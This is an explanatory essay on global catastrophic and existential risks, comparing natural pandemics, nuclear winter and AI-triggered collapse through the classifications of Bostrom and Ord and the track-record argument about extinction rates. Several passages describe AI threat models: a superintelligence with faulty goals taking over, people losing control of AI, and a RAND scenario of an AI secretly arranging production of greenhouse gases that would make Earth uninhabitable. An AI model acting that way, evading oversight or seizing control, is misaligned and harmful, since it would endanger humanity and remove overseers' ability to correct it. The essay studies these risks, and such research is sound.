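# Ancient and modern global catastrophic risks: pandemics, nuclear winter and AI-triggered collapse

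## What is a global catastrophic risk, and what makes one ancient or modern?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. Common examples include pandemics, nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and failures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who did much to establish the study of such risks, both separate the dangers humanity has always faced from those its own technology has created. Whether this distinction is useful depends on what counts as a catastrophe and which part of a disaster we consider when we call it old or new.

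The term "global catastrophic risk" has no agreed threshold. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) apply it loosely to anything that could do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, falls short. One that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars qualifies, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. They leave the definition vague between those figures and see no need for a precise cut-off.

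This threshold is lower than the name suggests. Ten million people are about one in 800 of a world population of 8 billion, and many past events meet it. Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Black Death, the influenza pandemic of 1918, both world wars, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the An Shi Rebellion of 756 to 763, among others. The research review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) describes global catastrophic risks in similar words but adds that they potentially threaten human civilisation. The An Shi Rebellion meets the 2008 threshold but did not come close to threatening human civilisation.

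### Existential risk

Bostrom (2002) had earlier singled out the worst of these risks in *Existential Risks*, which sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The paper calls a risk existential only if it is both global and terminal, so that its outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

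In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) redefined an existential risk as one that could cause the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". By "premature" he means before humanity has reached technological maturity, a state in which its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. The word "desirable" is included because a civilisation could survive, and even flourish technically, but still lose what mattered. Bostrom refers to intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens* because he would not count it as extinction if our descendants changed too much to belong to the same species.

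The case for putting these risks in a separate category comes largely from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He held that the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Bostrom roughly calculates that if the Earth can support a billion people at any one time for a billion years, extinction would prevent 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each.

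That sum gives full weight to people who may never be born, and many philosophers would not accept that. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be "depends very sensitively" on this disputed question. But whether humanity survives a disaster is a matter of fact, so a reader can use the two terms without accepting that ethical view.

### Collapse and extinction

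A collapse is a large loss of a civilisation's technology, institutions and usually population, which humanity survives but may not recover from. Whether it is existential depends on the recovery. Bostrom describes an "unrecovered collapse", in which humanity never regains much of its present economic and technological capability, and a "recurrent collapse", an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. He treats both as existential catastrophes but thinks neither would come about easily. One might expect survivors to rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why people would not rebuild. A recurrent collapse would need an even more unusual cause, one strong enough to bring down global civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and likely to return each time people rebuild to a certain level.

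Human extinction would require far more than mass death. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans, in every environment they inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. It would also have to outpace people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, writes in the Scientific American opinion article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

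The following figures apply the same arithmetic to a population of 8 billion.

| Share killed | Survivors | For comparison |
|---|---:|---|
| 0.125 per cent | 7.99 billion | The 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe |
| 5 per cent | 7.6 billion | The upper estimate for the 1918 influenza, at today's population |
| 99 per cent | 80 million | Parfit's lesser nuclear war |
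| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Vermeer's pathogen |
| 99.9999 per cent | 8,000 | Still above "a few thousand" |

Eight thousand survivors may be enough people for a viable population, but they might still die out if they were scattered over every continent and many were injured or without food. Bostrom was unsure whether humans living in stone-age conditions would resist extinction any better than other animals do. In their review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that many of the risks they cover could cause a global catastrophe but are unlikely to wipe out the species in isolation. They consider combinations of these risks the more realistic danger.

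The arithmetic is more reassuring about hazards that strike and then pass than about a lasting change to the whole planet. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues began with the hypothesis that no scenario could show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat. They eventually conceded that if an AI system could arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of certain very potent greenhouse gases unnoticed, the gases would make all of Earth uninhabitable for people.

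### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A disaster's death toll depends on more than the event that starts it. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations reference site PreventionWeb, defines three components that specialists in disaster risk separate. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is the set of physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm.

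Two earthquakes in early 2010 illustrate the scheme. On 12 January, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck near Port-au-Prince, the capital of Haiti. On 27 February, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile and released about 500 times as much energy. Yet Lovett's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti* reports early death tolls of an estimated 230,000 in Haiti and 708 in Chile. According to the Center for Global Development, the Haitian government later raised its figure to 316,000, nearly 3.5 per cent of the country's population, though the Center cautions that such tolls are uncertain.

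Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* attributes the contrast to differences in exposure and particularly in vulnerability. Chile, with its long history of earthquakes, had stricter building codes, and engineers had designed its modern buildings to withstand shaking. Location and depth also mattered. According to EARTH Magazine's *Chile's quake larger but less destructive than Haiti's*, the Haitian earthquake struck only 25 kilometres from the capital at a depth of 13 kilometres, while the Chilean one was 25 kilometres deep and farther from populated areas. Distance from cities affects exposure, construction affects vulnerability, and depth is part of the hazard itself. We cannot tell from this comparison how many lives each factor saved.

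The same scheme fits global disasters. In a pandemic, the hazard is the pathogen, exposure depends on who comes into contact with it, and vulnerability depends on people's immunity and medical care. In a nuclear winter, the hazard is sudden climate cooling. Anyone who depends on the affected harvests is exposed, and those without food reserves are the most vulnerable. With AI, the hazard is harmful action by the systems or by people using them. Exposure depends on how many essential services the systems can reach, and vulnerability depends on whether those services can run without AI.

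### Dating a hazard by its trigger

Few large disasters look purely natural or purely human once their components are considered separately. Bostrom and Cirkovic call earthquake risk "a joint venture between Nature and Man", since people choose where and how to build. They add that nature also affects the harm nuclear weapons do, since wind, temperature and rain influence where the fallout lands and whether a firestorm breaks out. "Ancient" and "modern" therefore need to refer to a single component to have a definite meaning, and the trigger, the event that starts the hazard, is the easiest to date.

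An ancient hazard has a trigger that existed before industrial technology, such as an emerging disease or a volcanic eruption. A modern hazard has a trigger that cannot exist without modern technology, such as a nuclear war or a failure of advanced AI. The labels refer only to the trigger, not to the age of the exposure or the vulnerability. Viruses have passed from animals to people for as long as people have existed, so one that does so today is an ancient hazard, even if an airliner then carries it to another continent.

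This is similar to the distinction Bostrom and Ord draw between natural and anthropogenic risks, but not identical. The An Shi Rebellion was entirely human in origin and needed no industrial technology, so its trigger was both ancient and anthropogenic. Infectious disease is also hard to classify. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins place all biological agents, including natural pandemics, among threats "caused or closely linked to human activity", although pathogens were crossing into humans long before there were cities. Under the trigger definition, pandemics can be ancient or modern, and those caused by a pathogen that people have modified or made in a laboratory are modern.

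Three cases test the division.

A natural pandemic begins when a pathogen that arose in nature starts to spread among people, which requires no technology. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population.

Nuclear winter is years of global cooling caused by soot from the fires that follow a nuclear war. Crops would fail, and famine could kill people in countries that were not bombed. Nuclear winter requires many nuclear weapons, so it was not possible before 1945.

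An AI-triggered collapse is one that starts with the behaviour, use or failure of AI systems. These systems did not exist a generation ago. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two broad routes to catastrophe: people could turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it.

### What has happened and what has not

Pandemics have killed vast numbers of people many times, but nuclear winter and AI-triggered collapse have never occurred, so the evidence for the three risks differs in kind. Historians and epidemiologists can estimate how many people died in the 1918 influenza pandemic, though with wide margins of error. The evidence for nuclear winter comes from climate models, and the argument about AI relies on reasoning about systems more capable than any people have lived with so far.

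Bostrom and Cirkovic see such differences as a matter of degree. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters and tracking the objects that miss the Earth. For many other risks, analysts have neither enough data nor well-tested models, so they must rely on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement. The two editors argue that studying only the measurable risks would mean ignoring many of the largest.

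Bostrom takes probability to be the best current estimate, so something can be a risk even if it later proves to have been impossible. His example is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people feared at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and he calls this the first man-made existential risk, though physicists now know that it could not have happened. In a later paper, he compares the situation to a dark cave that may house a hungry lion. It is sensible to stay out even if the cave is in fact empty. The comparison is fair, but on this view ignorance alone can make a risk look large, and two careful people with the same scanty evidence can give very different estimates. Vermeer reports that his team doubted whether numerical forecasts of extinction by AI were of much use to policymakers.

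Ancient hazards have a much longer record than nuclear weapons or advanced AI. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, infer from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. This bound applies only to extinction, so another pandemic on the scale of 1918 would not change it.

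## How do Bostrom and Ord sort the risks?

Between 2002 and 2020, Bostrom and Ord produced four classifications of the largest risks, one of them with Cirkovic. Pandemics, nuclear war and AI change categories from one classification to the next, partly because some group risks by cause and others by outcome, meaning the condition humanity would end up in, and a hazard with one cause can have several outcomes.

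### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The grid of scope and intensity in Bostrom's 2002 paper separates the great epidemics from existential risks. He lists influenza, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS, along with both world wars, among the disasters that people have learned to manage by trial and error. These disasters were endurable in the grid's terms, and he calls even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" because none decided the long-term fate of the species.

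Bostrom thought there were probably no significant existential risks until the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the impact of a comet or asteroid large enough to destroy the species. The atomic test of 1945 was the first human-made one, and a much greater one followed when the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals. He did not count every nuclear war as an existential risk, because he thought some, such as an exchange between India and Pakistan, could destroy the cities attacked but would not permanently destroy humanity's potential.

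This claim does not fit easily with his own definition of probability as the best estimate on the evidence available at the time. Someone who lived through the Black Death had little reason to be sure that anyone would survive it. Bostrom recognises the difficulty in a note to his 2013 paper and allows that one could count pandemics and close encounters with comets as large early existential risks. In the main text, he says only that such risks arguably date from 1945 if we exclude those that people cannot influence.

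The 2002 paper then divides existential risks into four classes. The definitions of two classes refer to "posthumanity", Bostrom's term for a society of people, or their successors, with greatly enhanced minds and bodies and much longer lives.

- **Bang:** intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- **Crunch:** human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
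- **Shriek:** humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

These classes describe outcomes, so an asteroid and an engineered virus can both cause a bang. Bostrom ranked eleven possible bangs by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

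Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology first, such as self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that could consume the biosphere. He put nuclear holocaust second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in third, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and a genetically engineered biological agent fifth. Naturally occurring disease was ninth, just ahead of an asteroid or comet impact.

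Even Bostrom's entry on natural disease is largely about modern life. He asks what would have happened if AIDS had been as contagious as the common cold, then points out that increased travel, food trade and city living may make a global pandemic more likely than ever. Later, he says that human activity creates the top risks in all four classes, and he lists the exceptions among the significant risks. The list includes impacts but not natural disease, even though he ranks disease as more likely to cause extinction. He may already have regarded pandemics as partly a human product, but he does not say so.

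Bostrom puts nuclear war in two classes. He counts it as a bang because we cannot rule out that it would kill everyone, since the climatic effects are poorly understood and future arsenals could exceed those of the Cold War. It would be a crunch if people survived an all-out war but failed to rebuild. Earlier generations have used up much of the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach, so a second industrial civilisation might be harder to build than the first. However, the survivors might have good records of what their predecessors knew, which would help them.

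AI has an even wider range of outcomes. In Bostrom's example of a bang, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A superintelligence with faulty goals could also take over without ending intelligent life, which he lists as a shriek. The shrieks also include a world in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its values on everyone else. In a footnote to the crunches, he considers a more limited machine that holds humanity back indefinitely, though he is unsure how to classify it.

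In his 2002 scheme, Bostrom includes "technological arrest", in which humanity never reaches the posthuman stage, among the crunches. By his definition, a humanity that gave up technology to stay safe would still suffer an existential catastrophe. Someone who doesn't think humanity ought to become posthuman has little reason to accept this, but it explains why Bostrom can blame technology for the greatest risks and still want more of it.

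### Nature, accident and hostility

Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book sorts risks by cause, with its chapters on particular risks divided into three parts. "Risks from nature" covers supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space. "Risks from unintended consequences" includes climate change, pandemics, AI and accidents in physics experiments. "Risks from hostile acts" covers nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism.

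The editors accept that most infectious diseases arise from nature in some sense, but they did not put pandemics under nature because, they argue, the evolution and spread of pathogens depend heavily on human civilisation. Germs could spread worldwide only after travel routes had connected the inhabited continents, and a highly contagious disease can now reach almost anywhere in the world within days or weeks. They also cite the virologist Edwin Kilbourne's point, from his chapter, that as people's food and habits become more alike, a single pathogen can spread through more of the population before anyone recognises the danger.

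Much of this argument concerns exposure, which does not make the trigger modern. Human choices also affect the harm from hazards that the editors class as natural. By their account, the world's grain stocks would last about two months, while a supervolcanic eruption might shorten growing seasons for several years. Many of the deaths would result from a lack of stored food, yet the editors still count supervolcanoes as a risk from nature. The difference may be that civilisation affects how pathogens evolve but not when volcanoes erupt.

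The line between accident and hostility is also unclear. Nuclear war comes under hostile acts, but the editors warn that one could start by mistake. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for a missile launched from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A war that began this way would have started by accident, even though the weapons exist for hostile purposes.

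The chapter on biotechnology appears under hostile acts, but it also covers natural disease and laboratory accidents. In one example, Australian researchers looking for a way to control the country's rabbits added a gene to the mousepox virus, hoping to make infected animals sterile. The altered virus unexpectedly suppressed the animals' immune systems and killed them all, including some that had been vaccinated. The researchers had no hostile intent, but someone else could use the same technique to make a weapon.

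The book's chapter on AI, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, concentrates on two kinds of mistake by AI developers. In a philosophical failure, the designers give a superintelligence a goal that sounds good but turns out to be misguided or worthless. In a technical failure, they choose a good goal but build a system that does not pursue it. Both are clearly unintended consequences, but using AI to carry out an attack would be a hostile act in the ordinary sense.

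Bostrom and Cirkovic write that their division of the risks is "for convenience only" and that the choice of category is "often fairly arbitrary". A risk can also change category over time. Famine may once have been mainly a risk from nature, caused by drought or a shortage of prey, but the editors think it now tends to result from market failure, war and social breakdown.

This caveat affects one of the book's main conclusions, that the most likely global catastrophic risks all seem to arise from human activities. The editors call pandemic disease one of the biggest such risks today, so they could not have said "all" if they had classed pandemics as natural. Their conclusion would still hold for most of the other large risks in the book, but it includes pandemics only because of a choice they describe as arbitrary.

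### Cause and outcome side by side

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom used both kinds of classification and kept them separate. He divided existential risks by cause into natural risks and anthropogenic ones, which arise from human activity. His examples of natural risks are asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, earthquakes and gamma-ray bursts, which are intense flashes of radiation from distant cosmic explosions. He expected most of the danger to come from future technologies and named advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

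An engineered pandemic is therefore anthropogenic, and so is a nuclear war. Bostrom does not list natural pandemics as an example of either kind of risk. The omission matters because he uses the division to argue that humanity has a long record of surviving natural risks and no record of surviving the new ones. A natural pandemic fits that argument poorly, since the pathogen may be of an ancient kind while the conditions in which it spreads are new.

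For outcomes, he replaced the bangs and whimpers with four new classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Unrecovered and recurrent collapse belong here, as does "plateauing", in which progress levels off for good.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that allows only a small part of the value it could have achieved and that nobody can put right.
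- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them.

A pandemic or a nuclear war could lead to extinction if nobody survived, or to permanent stagnation if the survivors never recovered.

AI is harder to place. In Bostrom's example of flawed realisation, machines without conscious experience replace biological intelligence. Their civilisation might be rich and capable, but nobody would enjoy it. He also describes another kind of flawed realisation, in which competition among machine intelligences gradually destroys a good start.

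Bostrom defines humanity broadly, as intelligent life from Earth, which would seem to include machines built by people. If an AI system killed every human being and went on to build its own civilisation, most people would call that extinction, but it might not count as "human extinction" in Bostrom's sense. It could be a flawed realisation or, if the machines' lives had enough value, perhaps no existential catastrophe at all.

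Bostrom says the first two classes rest on purely descriptive criteria, while the other two require a value judgement. Two people who agreed on every fact about a nuclear war and its aftermath should be able to agree on whether it had caused extinction or permanent stagnation. They might still disagree about a world run by machines, because they would also have to decide what makes a future worth having.

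### The chapters of *The Precipice*

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) divides the risks into natural, anthropogenic and future ones, with a chapter for each. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, an article on the book for alumni, lists the natural risks as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions. The non-natural risks begin with nuclear weapons in 1945. The chapter on anthropogenic risks covers these weapons, climate change and other environmental damage. The chapter on future risks covers pandemics and "unaligned" AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with people's.

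These headings sort risks by both cause ("natural" and "anthropogenic") and time ("future"). Ord includes both engineered pandemics and AI takeover in his anthropogenic total. "Future" is an odd heading for disease, which has killed people throughout history, but it suits the engineered pathogens that worry Ord most.

In his table of estimates, Ord lists "naturally" arising pandemics among the anthropogenic risks, on a separate line from engineered pandemics, and leaves them out of the total for natural risk. He does this, and puts "naturally" in quotation marks, because people have done much to make pandemics more likely or more damaging, so even a natural one is partly anthropogenic. Humanity's long survival is therefore less reassuring about pandemics than about asteroids.

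Listing natural and engineered pandemics separately also keeps Ord's very different estimates for them from being merged under one heading. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* reports that *The Precipice* puts the chance of existential catastrophe by about the end of the century at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. The essay argues that Ord does not adequately support either figure.

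80,000 Hours' interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, released the week the book came out, follows a similar arrangement. Ord and his interviewer first discuss the total natural risk, then the difference between natural and anthropogenic risks. They discuss biological threats later, grouped with nuclear war and AI.

Like Bostrom, Ord classifies outcomes separately. He distinguishes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. Nuclear war could cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse, and AI could cause any of the three.

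### Where the three cases fall

Sorting risks by cause is useful for preventing a pandemic, because stricter rules for laboratories will not stop a virus from passing from a wild animal to a farmer. The cause matters less once an outbreak has begun. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom recommends the same measures against natural and engineered pandemics, including disease monitoring, stocks of medicine and rehearsals for quarantine. Sorting by outcome is most useful to anyone who wants to help survivors recover, whatever caused the disaster.

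The table shows where each scheme puts the three cases. The 2013 paper has two rows because it sorts risks by both cause and outcome. Bostrom does not classify pandemics by outcome himself, so the outcomes shown for them follow from his definitions.

| Scheme | Sorted by | Pandemics | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Outcome | Bang: engineered agent fifth, natural disease ninth | Bang, ranked second; possibly a crunch | Bang, ranked fourth; also a shriek |
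| Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | Cause | Unintended consequences; biotechnology under hostile acts | Hostile acts | Unintended consequences |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Cause | Engineered: anthropogenic; natural: not among the examples | Anthropogenic | Anthropogenic |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Outcome | Extinction or permanent stagnation | Extinction or permanent stagnation | Flawed realisation in his example; other classes possible |
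| Ord, 2020 | Cause and time | Future risks; both kinds outside the natural total | Anthropogenic risks | Future risks; within the anthropogenic total |

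## What does humanity's long survival show about ancient hazards?

*Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for at least 200,000 years. That would be very surprising if natural hazards often wiped out species like ours, so the risk of natural extinction is probably low. Bostrom and Ord rely on this track-record argument when they treat natural risks as smaller than the ones people have created. The argument covers all natural hazards together, including any that scientists have not yet discovered, but it applies only to extinction, and only to risks that have not grown.

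### From 2,000 centuries to an annual rate

Ord explains the argument in his 80,000 Hours interview. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1 per cent chance of ending it in each century, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about two in a billion. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, the chance of survival would be 14 per cent, so surviving this long would not be remarkable. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below about 1 in 2,000 a century.

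Snyder-Beattie, Ord and colleagues make the argument more exact. They assume that the risk of extinction is the same every year, at a rate μ, which is a fair approximation for many groups of organisms, judging by fossils. The probability that a species survives for at least t years is then e<sup>−μt</sup>, where e is about 2.718. We know t for humanity but not μ, so they calculate how probable our survival would have been at each possible rate and rule out the rates that would have made it extremely improbable.

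Their most cautious test excludes any annual extinction rate that would have made the chance of surviving for 200,000 years one in a million or less. The limit is the rate μ at which e<sup>−200,000μ</sup> equals 0.000001. Taking natural logarithms gives 200,000μ = 13.8, so μ is 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction over a century is 1 − e<sup>−100μ</sup>, which is 0.69 per cent, or about 1 in 145.

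A less cautious test excludes any extinction rate that would have given humanity less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long. The logarithm is then 2.3 instead of 13.8, and the limit falls to 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 1 in 870 a century. The paper reports only "modest confidence" in this figure. Both limits fall further if we count humanity's survival from an earlier date, as the table shows.

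| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual limit, 1-in-10 test | Annual limit, one-in-a-million test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

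These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. Still, few people would call the most cautious limit, a 1 in 145 chance of extinction this century, negligible. In the same interview, Ord says the total natural risk can't be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 a century. The formula gives a limit close to that, 1 in 8,700, only with the 1-in-10 test and the whole history of *Homo*.

The longer record is also harder to interpret. *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals all died out during those 2 million years, and the genus survived because other human species remained. Now only ours is left. The longer record limits estimates of the chance of losing every human species, which is not quite the same as the chance of losing ours, so the figures for 200,000 or 315,000 years are safer to use.

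### What a short record rules out

A short record can rule out much less. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, so the same formula divides 2.3 by 80 and gives an upper limit of 2.9 per cent a year, or about 1 in 35, for the risk of extinction by nuclear war. At that rate, humanity would have a 94 per cent chance of dying out within the next century. The limit is not an estimate of the danger. It means only that 80 years of survival would not be very surprising even if the risk were that high.

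Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, and no catastrophe has destroyed it everywhere at once. By the same 1-in-10 test, this excludes annual rates above about 1 in 4,300, or 2.3 per cent a century. This record is weaker evidence about today's connected world, because for most of that time civilisations on different continents had little or no contact, and one could fall without affecting the others. If we count only the last 200 years, when the world economy became industrial and closely connected, the limit rises to about 1 in 87 a year.

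*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses another formula, which gives a single estimate instead of a limit. If a disaster has not happened in n years, the formula puts its annual probability at 1/(3n). For natural extinction, n is 200,000 and the probability is about 1 in 600,000. For nuclear weapons, n was 77 when Baum wrote and the probability is about 1 in 230, about 2,600 times higher.

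That difference comes entirely from the lengths of the two records. The formula would assign the same 1 in 230 to any invention of 1945, however harmless. Ord says that the argument does not show anthropogenic risks to be high. Humanity's long survival gives us a reason to lower our initial guess about how dangerous asteroids are, but we have no comparable reason to lower our guess about nuclear weapons.

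We therefore need evidence about the newer risks themselves to argue that they are greater. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rough calculation based on President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If just 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. But Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement, and the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption.

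### Survivorship bias

People can study their history only if their ancestors survived. If thousands of planets had human populations and nearly all of them died out, the few surviving populations would each look back on an unbroken record and might wrongly conclude that they had never been in much danger. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this effect makes us systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would leave no observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that would have left nobody alive to discover them. Bostrom acknowledges in a note to his 2013 paper that the effect somewhat weakens the track-record argument.

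To find out how much it matters, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that early humans had to pass some further stage, such as language, writing or science, before anyone could estimate an extinction rate. They then recalculate the likelihood of each rate on the condition that humanity reached this stage before it died out. They try four assumptions about the timing:

- The stage arrives in a single step that is equally likely in any year, such as a chance mutation that makes complex language possible.
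- It arrives in a single step that becomes more likely with time, perhaps because the population grows.
- It requires several steps in sequence, as tools, culture and language develop.
- It takes a fixed number of years, and chance plays no part.

With the first assumption, the bias is always small. If science tends to arise quickly, the original limits hardly change. Even if science would normally take billions of years to arise, the most cautious limit rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the less cautious one rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

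Species that survived a high extinction risk by luck would usually have short histories. Suppose that natural hazards typically destroy a species like ours within 1,000 years, while science typically takes a million years to develop. Almost every such species would die out before it had any scientists. In the rare exceptions, science would have developed unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average. If science required two such steps, or if its chance of developing rose steadily over time, the typical history would still be only about 2,000 years long. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, which fits badly with a high extinction rate, even after allowing for the fact that only surviving species can study their past.

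The fixed-time model is different because it allows no early scientists. If science always takes exactly 195,000 years to develop, every species that has scientists has survived at least that long, whether the extinction rate is high or low, so we can't infer the rate from those years. Only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record would count, and by the 1-in-10 test they exclude only rates above about 1 in 2,200 a year. The second and third models behave similarly if their settings make early science almost impossible.

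The paper argues that this is implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, as in Ord's example, the odds of surviving for 200,000 years would be about two in a billion. (The paper gives 1 in 200 million, which does not match its own formula, but the difference does not affect the argument.) Anyone who accepts so unlikely an event must also hold that an early start to science was even less likely. The archaeological record suggests that the timing could have varied somewhat. Symbolic art and other signs of modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago.

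Art is very different from science, however, and the climate may have limited when science could begin. Baum notes that the mild climate of the past 10,000 years may have been crucial to the rise of civilisation. The only other warm interval in the last 200,000 years lasted from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. Suppose science could have begun only in one of these two periods. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would be roughly 100,000 times more likely to survive until the earlier period than the later one. The bias would therefore be serious only if science was at least 100,000 times less likely to begin in the earlier period. This is a strong assumption, but weaker than the fixed-time model's.

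In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom use the ages of planets instead of the history of life on Earth. If cosmic events frequently sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, since fewer of these events would have occurred before the observers evolved. Because the Earth formed relatively late, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. This is reassuring about events that would destroy all life on a planet, but a pandemic or an eruption could end humanity without coming close to sterilising the Earth.

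Other writers deny that there is any bias to correct. The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas holds that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it does not matter in itself whether we could have had different evidence. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, but she learns little about whether the pond has small ones, because they would have slipped through. If she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, however, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She should draw different conclusions in the two cases, even though she could not have caught a small fish in either.

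Thomas thinks our situation resembles the one with the specially designed net, because our survival so late in a long history is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. He accepts that, given our survival, past frequencies tend to understate the true rate of events that might have killed everyone. But he argues that our survival also makes a low rate more likely, and that the two effects cancel out. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point about an imaginary planet where a blue sky is a sign of fewer past catastrophes. People who see a blue sky tend to have had a lucky history, but the colour adds nothing to what they already know from the historical record.

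Ord says he tries not to rely on this area of philosophy, which he finds very confusing, and admits that some of its theories would cause problems for parts of his book. The dispute has a limited effect on the track-record argument. If Thomas is right, the limits need no correction, and even if he is wrong, the models give a large correction only when early science was close to impossible.

### Other species and past catastrophes

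Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compare their limits with the extinctions of other species. An ancient mammal's extinction has little to do with whether humans survived to study it, so this evidence is less open to survivorship bias.

The highest mammal estimate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for any one species. Other estimates from fossils are several times lower. Hominins (humans and our extinct relatives) seem to have died out somewhat faster than typical mammals. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years according to the fossils found so far, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record, but *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

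These rates are well below 1 in 87,000 a year, so they support the limits from the 200,000-year record. They support the limit of 1 in 870,000 less strongly, because the highest mammal estimate is above it. Our species may be safer than most mammals, since it is numerous, lives almost everywhere and eats almost anything. According to the paper, our lineage probably drove some of the other hominins to extinction, so those extinctions were probably not all natural.

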